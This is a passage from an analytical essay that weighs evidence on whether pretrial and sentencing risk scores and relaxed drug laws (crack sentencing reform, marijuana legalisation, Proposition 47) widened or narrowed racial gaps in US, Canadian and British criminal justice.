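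In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) used this change to study 142,089 cases, comparing defendants newly covered by the recommendation with high-risk defendants, who were not covered. The recommendation raised the share of defendants who got bail without payment by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, white and Black defendants with the same score received similar treatment, but afterwards white defendants were treated better than Black defendants with the same score if that score was low enough for the recommendation to apply.

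Albright also calculated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation:

| | Black defendants' disadvantage in getting bail without payment |
|---|---|
| Before the recommendations | 1.4 points |
| If judges had followed every recommendation | 3.3 points |
| What judges actually did | 9.3 points |

The gap therefore grew by about eight points. The score accounts for only about two of them, and the rest came from judges departing from the recommendations.

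If judges had always followed the recommendations, they would also have released many more people of both races. The release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society (2018), but it rose by only four, from 63 to 67 percent. The typical judge overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

Kentucky's risk scores did not differ greatly by race. *Race & Pretrial Risk Assessment* reports that, among about 46,000 defendants in the state, 49 percent of Black defendants and 53 percent of white defendants were rated low-risk. About 8 percent of each group were rated high-risk. Harcourt's arithmetic depends on a difference in ratings, so a small difference has a small effect.

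An earlier study of Kentucky, reported by The Intercept (2020), suggested that individual judges trusted the score less when the defendant was Black. Megan Stevenson, who has also studied the state's bail law, told the outlet that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants.

Albright's later analysis suggests that variation between judges explained most of the difference. When she compared defendants who had the same judge, the racial difference in the recommendation's effect shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant. More than half of Kentucky's counties had very few Black defendants, and judges in those counties followed the recommendations more often.

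Suppose a rural judge grants bail without payment to 60 percent of defendants and a city judge to 40 percent, and neither treats anyone differently by race. The rural judge sees 1,000 white and 50 Black defendants, while the city judge sees 500 white and 450 Black defendants. Across both courts, 53 percent of white defendants get bail without payment, but 42 percent of Black defendants do.

Albright thinks a recommendation protects judges from blame, because they can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. Elected judges in racially mixed counties may feel it protects them less. Her data fit this explanation but cannot show what the judges were thinking. The state could have reduced the disparity without changing the score, by getting city judges to follow the recommendations as often as rural judges did.

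### Sentencing in Virginia

In July 2002, Virginia introduced its risk score statewide for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. The legislature wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, so the scoring form recommended an alternative, such as probation, for those with the lowest scores. Judges could ignore the recommendation, and they followed it in only 44 percent of the cases where it applied.

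White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low-risk than Black defendants whose sentencing guidelines recommended the same punishment. To find out whether this affected sentences, Stevenson and Doleac compared the racial gap before and after the score arrived. They also followed the gap among defendants who were not eligible for a score, in case sentencing was changing for other reasons. The table shows how outcomes changed for Black defendants relative to white ones:

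| | Chance of jail or prison | Length of sentence |
|---|---|---|
| All courts studied | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Courts where the score had most influence | Up 4 points | Up 17% |
| Simulation in which judges always complied | Up 3.7 points | Up 8%, but could be chance |

The statewide data could not rule out a rise of about 12 percent in Black defendants' relative sentences, so the statewide result does not prove there was no effect. The second row is evidence for Harcourt, though the researchers called that analysis exploratory and the four-point rise was only weakly significant. The increase came partly from Black defendants' higher scores and partly from judges being more lenient towards white defendants than Black defendants with the same high scores.

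The simulated effect also depends on how much a low score reduces a sentence. The simulation assumed that everyone rated low-risk would avoid jail and prison entirely. When Stevenson and Doleac instead gave six or twelve months in jail to low-risk people who would otherwise have gone to prison, the racial effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant. If a low score shortens a prison term by two years, an 11-point gap in low-risk ratings adds an average of 2.6 months in prison per Black defendant. If it shortens the term by only one year, the gap adds half as much. A state can therefore limit the racial effect of a score by limiting how much the score can change a sentence.

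Judges' discretion helped young defendants. Those under 23 tended to have high risk scores because of their age, and if judges had always followed the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. It rose by four points because judges were often lenient with them. Requiring judges to follow the scores would have removed this leniency along with any racial bias in how judges used the scores.

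In 2013 Virginia revised the score and dropped employment and marital status, two of the four largest contributors to the racial gap in scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that racial disparities in sentencing changed. This finding gives little support to Starr, who wanted such factors removed, or to those who feared that removing them would worsen disparities by giving more weight to the criminal record.

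The score also did not reduce incarceration, because judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores but longer ones to people with high scores, and the two roughly cancelled out. There was no robust evidence that fewer people reoffended. The racial results come from the 2019 working paper. The abstract of the published version, by Stevenson and Doleac (2024), reports that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences, and does not mention race.

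### New Jersey and Milwaukee

New Jersey's reform is the closest to the one Harcourt was worried about, though it concerned jails rather than prisons. In January 2017 the state almost abolished money bail and began using the PSA in every county. Its judiciary compared the jail population on one day in October 2012 and one day in October 2018, and found that it had fallen from about 15,000 to about 8,500. Black people made up 54 percent on both days, and about 3,000 fewer of them were in jail on the later day.

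The Black share of the jail population did not rise, so a large reduction that relies partly on risk scores need not worsen the racial imbalance. But the figures cannot isolate the effect of the PSA. The jail population was already falling before 2017, and ending money bail helped people who could not pay, many of whom were Black, which might have offset a widening of the gap caused by the score.

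Milwaukee County revised a local risk score in 2011 and switched to the PSA in 2015. Its chief judge, Jeffrey Kremers, hoped this would correct old habits that left too many poor and minority defendants in jail. Meyn (2021), in *Race-Based Remedies in Criminal Law*, found that large disparities remained and argued that policing and prosecution worked against the reform. Police were seven times as likely to stop Black drivers as white drivers. An earlier review had found that prosecutors declined to charge 41 percent of white people arrested for possessing drug paraphernalia, compared with 27 percent of Black people.

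Meyn gives no racial figures from before and after either score was adopted, so his account cannot show whether the scores widened the gap, narrowed it or left it unchanged. He also notes that evaluations have yet to show that the PSA worsens racial disparities, although his source is an organisation that promotes the PSA.

Meyn's remedy is to subtract the average difference between racial groups. If white defendants in a county average 5 points and Black defendants average 7, the county would take two points off every Black defendant's score. This would equalise the averages whether the difference came from biased arrests or from real differences in offending. Meyn accepts this because he attributes both to discrimination. A judge worried about a violent defendant might not, because the defendant is no less dangerous if discrimination made him so. Meyn is more hopeful than most scholars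 that courts would allow the adjustment.

### Earlier release from federal prison

The US Justice Department created the risk instrument PATTERN under the First Step Act. Many federal prisoners can earn credits by taking part in programmes and use them to leave prison earlier. Prisoners with a minimum or low PATTERN risk rating can normally use their credits, while others need a warden's approval.

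In the data used to develop the first version of PATTERN, 7 percent of Black men and 21 percent of white men scored as minimum risk. A 2021 National Institute of Justice review found that the general score overestimated the risk of many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners compared with white prisoners, while the violence score underestimated the risk of some prisoners of colour. The Justice Department has since revised PATTERN, so these figures describe an early version.

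PATTERN distributes early release by risk, and a larger share of white prisoners than Black prisoners qualify easily, much as Harcourt feared. But nobody could earn these early-release credits before the Act, so Black prisoners who use them are better off than they would be without it. The credits probably widened the racial gap in time served while reducing the number of Black people in prison. We can't confirm this from the prison population alone, because the Act also let people serving old crack sentences, most of them Black, apply for shorter ones.

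### Parole and probation

Less is known about how risk scores affect parole decisions. *Preventive Justice* (Slobogin, 2021) cites a study by Mechoulan and Sahuguet which found that parole boards using actuarial instruments were not racially biased in choosing whom to release. This is evidence against prejudice in those boards' decisions, but the boards could still have released white prisoners at a higher rate if white prisoners were more likely to have low scores.

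As a counterexample, *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (Berk and Elzarka, 2019) reports that one probation tool justified much lighter supervision for low-risk people, who were disproportionately Black. Protesters opposed the tool anyway, and Berk and Elzarka thought the protesters had misunderstood it.

They give no figures by race, and "disproportionately" could mean several things. Suppose a city is half Black, and 700 of the 1,000 people on probation there are Black. A tool rates 280 of the Black people (40 percent) and 180 of the 300 white people (60 percent) as low-risk. Black people are then 61 percent of those who get lighter supervision, which is more than their share of the city. They are also 78 percent of those left under strict supervision, up from 70 percent. Berk and Harcourt would both be right, because the tool would have mostly helped Black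 people and also worsened the imbalance.

Berk and Elzarka also built a new score from the records of 300,000 people facing charges in a large metropolitan area. They left out juvenile arrests and arrests for minor offences, where police have the most discretion. The score predicted a violent arrest for 12 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants. If this result holds up, a designer can avoid a racial gap in ratings by choosing carefully which parts of a criminal record to count.

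The near-equal predictions may depend on a discrepancy between the draft's text and its results table. The text gives a violent rearrest rate of 7 percent for white defendants, but the white defendants in the table have a rate of 10 percent, almost the same as the Black rate. The score had also not yet been used in court.

### Scores that officials ignore

Pennsylvania judges mostly did not use the state's sentencing instrument, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), so it could not have done much good or harm. The reasons were largely organisational. Counties had different customs for the reports that judges read before sentencing, the state's sentencing commission had altered the instrument after years of opposition, and judges were poorly informed about it.

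Some officials also distrust prediction itself. Stevenson and Doleac quote a Virginia judge who said of the state's risk score, "I also don't go to psychics."

Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, met similar resistance when they gave public defenders software that predicted their clients' sentences. The lawyers had expressed strong interest beforehand, and the software's predictions were more accurate than theirs, but they used it so little that the researchers could not measure any effect on sentencing. Some did not want to change how they worked or doubted that the software would help. Others distrusted it because it lacked information they had about a case and because of the ethical choices involved in designing it.

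The experiment did not test risk scores or judges, so it provides no direct evidence about racial gaps. It does suggest that an instrument's accuracy is a poor guide to whether anyone will use it. If a state adopts a risk score and its racial gap does not change, the reason may simply be that judges did not use the score.

### Indigenous prisoners in Canada

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences in Canada, challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. He argued that researchers had developed and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled 7–2 that the service had broken its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to use accurate information. The service had known of concerns about the tools since 2000 and had not checked whether they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

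The ruling made the prison service, which has the data, responsible for checking whether the scores were wrong for Indigenous people, instead of requiring a prisoner to prove bias. The court did not find that the scores were wrong, and it rejected Ewert's claim that using them violated his constitutional rights.

Staff can override even a well-tested instrument. In 2022 Canada's auditor general examined the scale used to recommend security levels for new prisoners. When the scale recommended minimum security, staff chose a higher level about twice as often for Indigenous women as for other women. As in Kentucky, following the score more closely would have narrowed the gap. Prisoners held at higher security levels also find it harder to earn parole.

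### London's gang list and the European ban

London's Metropolitan Police began keeping the Gangs Violence Matrix in 2012, after the 2011 riots. Officers nominated people they believed belonged to gangs, and a formula rated each person's risk of violence as red, amber or green. Amnesty International reported in 2018 that 78 percent of the people on the list were Black, while Black people were 27 percent of those the police held responsible for serious youth violence.

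Those figures suggest that Black Londoners' share of the list far exceeded their share of the violence, although gang violence and youth violence differ. The formula is unlikely to be the main cause, because it scored only people officers had already chosen. In 2018, Britain's data protection regulator found serious breaches of the law. In 2022, the police accepted that they had operated the Matrix unlawfully and agreed to remove more than 1,000 people. They stopped using it in 2024. Nobody has shown how many people the police stopped or arrested because of the list, so its effect on the racial gap in criminal records is unknown.

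In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch revealed that Britain's Ministry of Justice had been working on a "homicide prediction project", which used police and government data to look for people at risk of committing murder. Statewatch warned that the project would reproduce racial bias from police records. The ministry described it as research, and there is no racial effect to measure until its predictions are used to make decisions.

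Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone. The ban does not cover AI that helps people assess someone's involvement in a crime using objective, verifiable facts linked to that crime, and it generally does not cover predictions about places. The Act does not bind British police because Britain has left the EU.

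The word "solely" makes the ban narrow. An AI system that relied partly on past convictions would probably count as "high-risk", so it would be legal but subject to testing and human oversight. Those duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. A simple points table like the PSA might not count as AI. The ban therefore does little about the scores Harcourt criticised, because they rely on recorded facts such as past convictions, which the Act treats more leniently.

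### How far the prediction held

Kentucky is the clearest case of a racial gap widening after officials attached recommendations to a risk score, and most of the increase came from judges who did not follow those recommendations. Racial gaps in sentencing probably also widened in the Virginia courts that relied most on the score, but there was no detectable change across the state as a whole. New Jersey cut its jail population by almost half without raising the Black share. For Milwaukee, Pennsylvania, London and the probation tool Berk described, the published figures are not enough to separate the effect of a score from other factors.

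Harcourt's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong, but his critics have not shown that risk scores narrow racial gaps. The evidence that they can comes mainly from simulations in which judges follow the scores, and in Virginia even such a simulation pointed to a slightly wider gap.

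## What happened to racial gaps when criminal laws were relaxed

If choices about what to punish help cause racial gaps, reversing one of those choices should narrow the gaps. Since 2010, Congress, several states and California voters have relaxed drug laws that fell heavily on Black people, which lets researchers test this prediction.

Drug use and policing often change at the same time as the law, so a fair test also needs a comparison with people or offences that the change did not affect. Even then, a narrower gap would not prove that lawmakers had aimed the old law at a minority. If a law punishes Black people at a higher rate for any reason, including a real difference in offending, repealing it will usually spare a larger share of Black people than of others.

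### Ratios and differences

A gap between two rates can be a ratio, which is one rate divided by the other, or a difference, which is one rate minus the other. In an invented state, police each year arrest 400 of every 100,000 Black residents and 100 of every 100,000 white residents. The table shows what might happen if the state relaxed its drug law, or if it began a crackdown instead:

| | Black arrest rate | White arrest rate | Ratio | Difference |
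|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 400 | 100 | 4.0 | 300 |
| After relaxing the law | 120 | 20 | 6.0 | 100 |
| After a crackdown | 600 | 250 | 2.4 | 350 |

Relaxing the law raises the ratio of Black to white rates but greatly narrows the difference between them, while the crackdown does the reverse. The difference is a better guide to how many extra Black people a law burdens. The ratio is closer to what Harcourt means by racial imbalance, because it determines what share of the people arrested or imprisoned are Black.

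### Crack sentences after 2010

The Fair Sentencing Act of 2010 raised the amount of crack that brings a five-year minimum sentence from 5 grams to 28, and the amount for a ten-year minimum from 50 grams to 280. The amounts for powder cocaine stayed the same, so the ratio of powder to crack that brings the same minimum fell from 100:1 to 18:1. Carl, the invented dealer with 5 grams of crack, would no longer face a minimum sentence.

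Because the Act did not change the penalties for powder, powder sentences provide a comparison. The U.S. Sentencing Commission reported these averages:

| Fiscal year | Crack | Powder | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 128 months | 84 months | 44 months |
| 2010 | 108 months | 81 months | 27 months |
| 2013 | 96 months | 79 months | 17 months |

After the Fair Sentencing Act, crack sentences fell by twelve months and powder sentences by only two, which suggests the Act made a difference. But the gap had narrowed even more in the three years before it. The U.S. Sentencing Commission had lowered its recommended sentences for crack in 2007, and the Supreme Court had allowed judges to depart from the 100-to-1 ratio if they disagreed with it.

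The number of people sentenced for crack trafficking halved, from 4,730 in 2010 to 2,366 in 2014, while the Black share rose from 79 to 83 percent. Federal courts sentenced about 11 Black people for every white person in 2010 and about 13 in 2014, but the difference between the number of Black and white people sentenced shrank from almost 3,400 to about 1,800. The Fair Sentencing Act of 2010 may not have caused all of the fall in sentences, because crack use and crack prosecutions were already declining.

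Some prosecutors also weakened the Act's effect. *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing* (Tuttle, 2025) examined the drug amounts recorded in about 50,000 crack cases. Before 2010, about 0.5 percent of cases involved 280 to 290 grams. After the Act made 280 grams the threshold for a ten-year minimum, that share rose by 3.4 percentage points among Black and Hispanic defendants and by 1.4 points among white defendants.

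A prosecutor can raise the recorded amount without finding more drugs. An informant may testify about earlier sales, or the prosecutor may hold one member of a group responsible for everything the group sold. Tuttle found no sign that dealers or police had changed their behaviour, and traced the extra cases to 20 to 30 percent of prosecutors. Before 2010, the recorded amounts between 60 and 280 grams were nearly identical across races, so a difference in how much people sold probably doesn't explain the racial difference. That difference was larger in states where people more often searched Google for a racial slur.

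The white sample was small. It had only 544 cases after 2010, and about nine of them fell in the 280-to-290-gram range. To check whether chance could explain the result, Tuttle randomly assigned white defendants to that range at the Black and Hispanic rate. A racial difference as large as the real one appeared in only six of 500 attempts. The Act still shortened sentences overall, but it would have shortened them more if prosecutors had not adjusted to the new threshold.

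The Act also left the effect of criminal history on sentences largely unchanged. Federal guidelines recommend much longer sentences for "career offenders", people with at least two earlier convictions for violence or drug trafficking. They made up 15 percent of crack offenders in 2005 and 20 percent in 2013. Convictions from the years of heaviest drug enforcement could still add years to a sentence after Congress relaxed the law.

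*The Declining Significance of Race in Criminal Sentencing* (Light, 2021) found that Black defendants' federal sentences were on average nearly three years longer than white defendants' in 2009, but less than six months longer in 2018. Among drug offenders, the gap fell from 47 months to zero. Crack sentencing reform probably contributed, but averages also change with the mix of cases. If prosecutors charged more white people with serious methamphetamine offences, the gap would shrink without any Black defendant receiving a shorter sentence.

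### People already in prison

When Congress shortens a sentence, people already serving the old one do not automatically benefit. Someone sentenced in July 2010 for selling 60 grams of crack faced a ten-year minimum, but the minimum was five years for someone sentenced that September for the same amount, even if the sale took place before the Act. The Supreme Court has called reforms that leave earlier sentences alone "the norm". Reason's *Why prisoners continue to serve sentences that Congress has deemed unjust* (2026) criticises this default as illogical and immoral.

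The Sentencing Commission applied its new crack guidelines to existing prisoners in 2011, and 6,880 people had received shorter sentences by December 2014. But the commission could not change the minimum sentences set by Congress. Congress did not extend its own changes to earlier cases until the First Step Act of 2018, which led to the early release of about 2,400 people, according to Townhall's *Congress Misses Another Chance to Correct Blatantly Unjust Crack Penalties* (2022).

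More than 90 percent of the people whose crack sentences were reduced are Black, according to the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, which campaigns for equal crack and powder penalties. Applying the reform to existing prisoners therefore narrowed the racial gap in time served, both as a ratio and as a difference. It also seems to have done little harm to public safety. Hunt, Maass and Kostyshak (2018) found that people released early under the 2011 change reoffended at the same rate as those who served their full sentences.

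The 18-to-1 ratio remains in federal law. The House of Representatives voted 361 to 66 in 2021 to abolish it, but the bill stalled in the Senate, according to Princeton SPIA (2024). Some Republican senators preferred a ratio of 2.5 to 1. In December 2022 the attorney general, Merrick Garland, told prosecutors to treat crack like powder, but the policy was temporary and covered only new cases, according to Mother Jones (2022).

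### Marijuana legalisation

Marijuana arrests have fallen by about three-quarters since 2007, partly because many states legalised the drug, but the Black share of possession arrests has grown. Assuming Black people were about 14 percent of the population throughout, their arrest rate for possession rose from about 2.8 times everyone else's in 2013 to 4.3 times in 2023.

Even so, the racial difference in arrest rates would have shrunk if the overall arrest rate fell by more than about 37 percent. It very probably did, although gaps in the FBI's data make the exact change uncertain. Legalisation has therefore probably spared many Black people an arrest, while leaving a larger racial disparity, measured as a ratio, among the arrests that remain.

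The national ratio can rise without police in any state becoming more unequal. If Vermont legalises marijuana and Georgia does not, a larger share of the remaining arrests will come from Georgia, which has a far larger Black population. That can raise the Black share of national arrests even if Georgia's police change nothing.

Legalisation has not eliminated the gap within states either. The ACLU found a gap in states including Colorado and Washington State, where voters had legalised marijuana in 2012. California legalised it in 2016 and still had a large gap in 2025. Adults in California can smoke it at home but not on the street, so legalisation helps people with a private garden more than people without one, much as the drinking law in Washington, D.C., does.

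These figures do not isolate the effect of legalisation. That would require following each state's Black and white arrest rates before and after the change, alongside those of similar states that kept the ban.

### Proposition 47 in California

In November 2014, Californians approved Proposition 47, which reduced drug possession and some property crimes from felonies to misdemeanours. Jail bookings quickly fell by 10.4 percent, according to the Public Policy Institute of California. The gap between Black and white arrest rates narrowed by about 5.9 percent, and the gap in booking rates by about 8.2 percent.

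The drop in bookings may not have improved the ratio of Black to white booking rates. If every group's rate had fallen by 10.4 percent, the difference between the Black and white rates would have shrunk by 10.4 percent and the ratio would have stayed the same. The difference shrank by slightly less, so the ratio may even have risen a little. Black Californians still benefited, because fewer of them went to jail.

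The change in incarceration was larger. The difference between the shares of Black and white Californians behind bars fell from 4.5 to 2.8 percentage points, according to PPIC. About half of that decline came after Proposition 47. The rest came earlier, so the gap might have kept narrowing somewhat without the new law. The researchers see a causal effect. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they describe "strong evidence of meaningful decreases" in racial disparities after some of California's reforms and suggest that other states could do the same.

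Proposition 47 made drug possession a less serious crime but did not legalise it. A conviction can still lead to jail, so it still counts under the Public Safety Assessment. The reform therefore narrowed the racial gap in who was locked up more than it can narrow the gap in who has a criminal record.

### Black and white imprisonment since 2000

Nationally, the racial gap in imprisonment has narrowed for two decades. Sabol, Wallace and Johnson (2022), in *Justice Systems Disparities*, compared Black and white adults in state prisons, which hold most American prisoners:

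| | 2000 | 2019 or 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Black imprisonment rate divided by white rate | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| Black admission rate divided by white rate | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| Expected time in prison, Black | 2.2 years | 2.5 years |
| Expected time in prison, white | 2.0 years | 1.8 years |

The difference between Black and white imprisonment rates also fell. In 2000, nearly 2,500 of every 100,000 Black adults and fewer than 300 of every 100,000 white adults were in state prisons, according to City Journal. The Black rate then fell by nearly half, so the difference dropped from about 2,200 per 100,000 to a little over 1,000.

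Drug offences accounted for about half of the fall in the overall ratio. The Black arrest rate for drugs fell by 52 percent between 2000 and 2020, while the white rate fell by 7 percent. This fits the idea that the war on drugs had widened the gap, but it does not show that changes in the law narrowed it.

New sentencing laws seem to have done little to narrow the racial gap in imprisonment. *State Sentencing Reforms Had Little Impact on Racial Disparities in Imprisonment* (Council on Criminal Justice, 2024) examined more than 700 laws passed in 12 states between 2010 and 2020. With minor exceptions, the laws had negligible effects on the gap and mostly put into law what police, prosecutors and judges were already doing. Deciding where and how to enforce a law is also a criminalisation choice, so this result does not count against the argument's first step. It suggests that officials can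 narrow a gap before legislators act. But drug use had also shifted from cocaine to opioids, and dealers had moved from street corners to phones. The study did not measure how much either change mattered.

More white people also went to prison. The white admission rate rose by 11 percent between 2000 and 2019, while the Black rate fell by about half. The pattern was stronger among women. Among women, the Black imprisonment rate fell from 6.3 to 1.8 times the white rate by 2020, partly because the white rate had risen by 57 percent. That increase narrowed the gap by making white women worse off, without benefiting Black women.

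According to the latest official figures, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Race and Prisons*, state and federal prisons at the end of 2023 held 1,218 of every 100,000 Black adults and 231 of every 100,000 white adults, a ratio of 5.3. This ratio is not directly comparable with the 2020 figure of 4.9, which covers only state prisons. Over the ten years to 2023, the Black rate fell by 33 percent and the white rate by 22 percent, which implies a ratio of about 6.1 in 2013.

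But progress may be stalling. The Black imprisonment rate rose by 2 percent from 2022 to 2023 and the white rate by 1 percent, according to Drug Policy Facts' *Imprisonment Rates In the US By Race, Gender, and Ethnicity*. The Sentencing Project's *Mass Incarceration Trends* (2026) reports that the total prison population began growing again in 2022 after falling for nearly a decade.

### Harcourt's forecast

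Harcourt predicted that using risk scores to reduce the prison population would worsen its racial imbalance. The use of risk scores spread, the prison population fell and the imbalance shrank, so if the scores worsened the imbalance, the effect was too small to reverse the national trend.

This does not refute his forecast, because the gap might have narrowed further without risk scores. Suppose a state's parole boards adopt a score, and the Black imprisonment rate then falls from eight to five times the white rate. If it would have fallen to four times without the score, the score made the gap wider than it would have been, even though the gap shrank overall.

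Half of the fall in the national ratio came between 2000 and 2005, before Harcourt made his prediction, and the ratio fell more slowly afterwards. The slowdown could be a sign of harm from risk scores, but it could also mean that the easiest gains, from fewer drug arrests, had come first.

The figures for time in prison fit Harcourt's argument better. White prisoners' expected stays became shorter while Black prisoners' became longer, as one would expect if officials released people by risk and white prisoners had lower scores. But Sabol and colleagues did not study risk scores, and longer terms for violent crimes could produce the same pattern. Separating these explanations would require comparing places that adopted scores with similar places that did not.

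### Sending fewer people to prison

Harcourt's remedy was to send fewer people to prison. The trend since 2000 supports him, because the racial gap in imprisonment narrowed mostly because fewer Black people were sent to prison, while the racial gap in time served widened.

The imprisonment ratio is roughly the admissions ratio multiplied by the ratio of time served. In 2000 that was 7.4 × 1.1, or about 8.1. The later figures give 3.2 × 1.4, or about 4.5, slightly below the actual ratio of 4.9, probably because prisons still held many people admitted years earlier. If the ratio of time served had stayed at 1.1, the result would have been about 3.5. Fewer admissions can therefore narrow the gap considerably, but longer stays can partly offset that.

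The effect also depends on whom the state stops sending to prison. Suppose a state each year imprisons 300 of every 100,000 Black adults and 100 of every 100,000 white adults. If it stops imprisoning people for drug possession, and the rates fall to 150 and 70, the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate drops from 3 to about 2.1. If it instead stops imprisoning people with no earlier convictions, the rates might fall to 240 and 50. The difference between the rates would shrink slightly, from 200 to 190, but the ratio would rise to 4.8. Harcourt's objection to releasing people by risk score applies equally to keeping people out of prison because they have no earlier convictions.

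The easiest reductions in the racial gap may also be over. By 2019, Black and white people arrested for drug or property crimes were almost equally likely to enter prison on a new sentence. Violent crime, for which about two-thirds of prisoners are serving time, accounts for a growing share of the remaining gap in admissions. To narrow that gap much further, states would have to reduce violence in Black neighbourhoods or keep some people convicted of violence out of prison. It is much harder to persuade voters to accept the latter than shorter sentences for crack.
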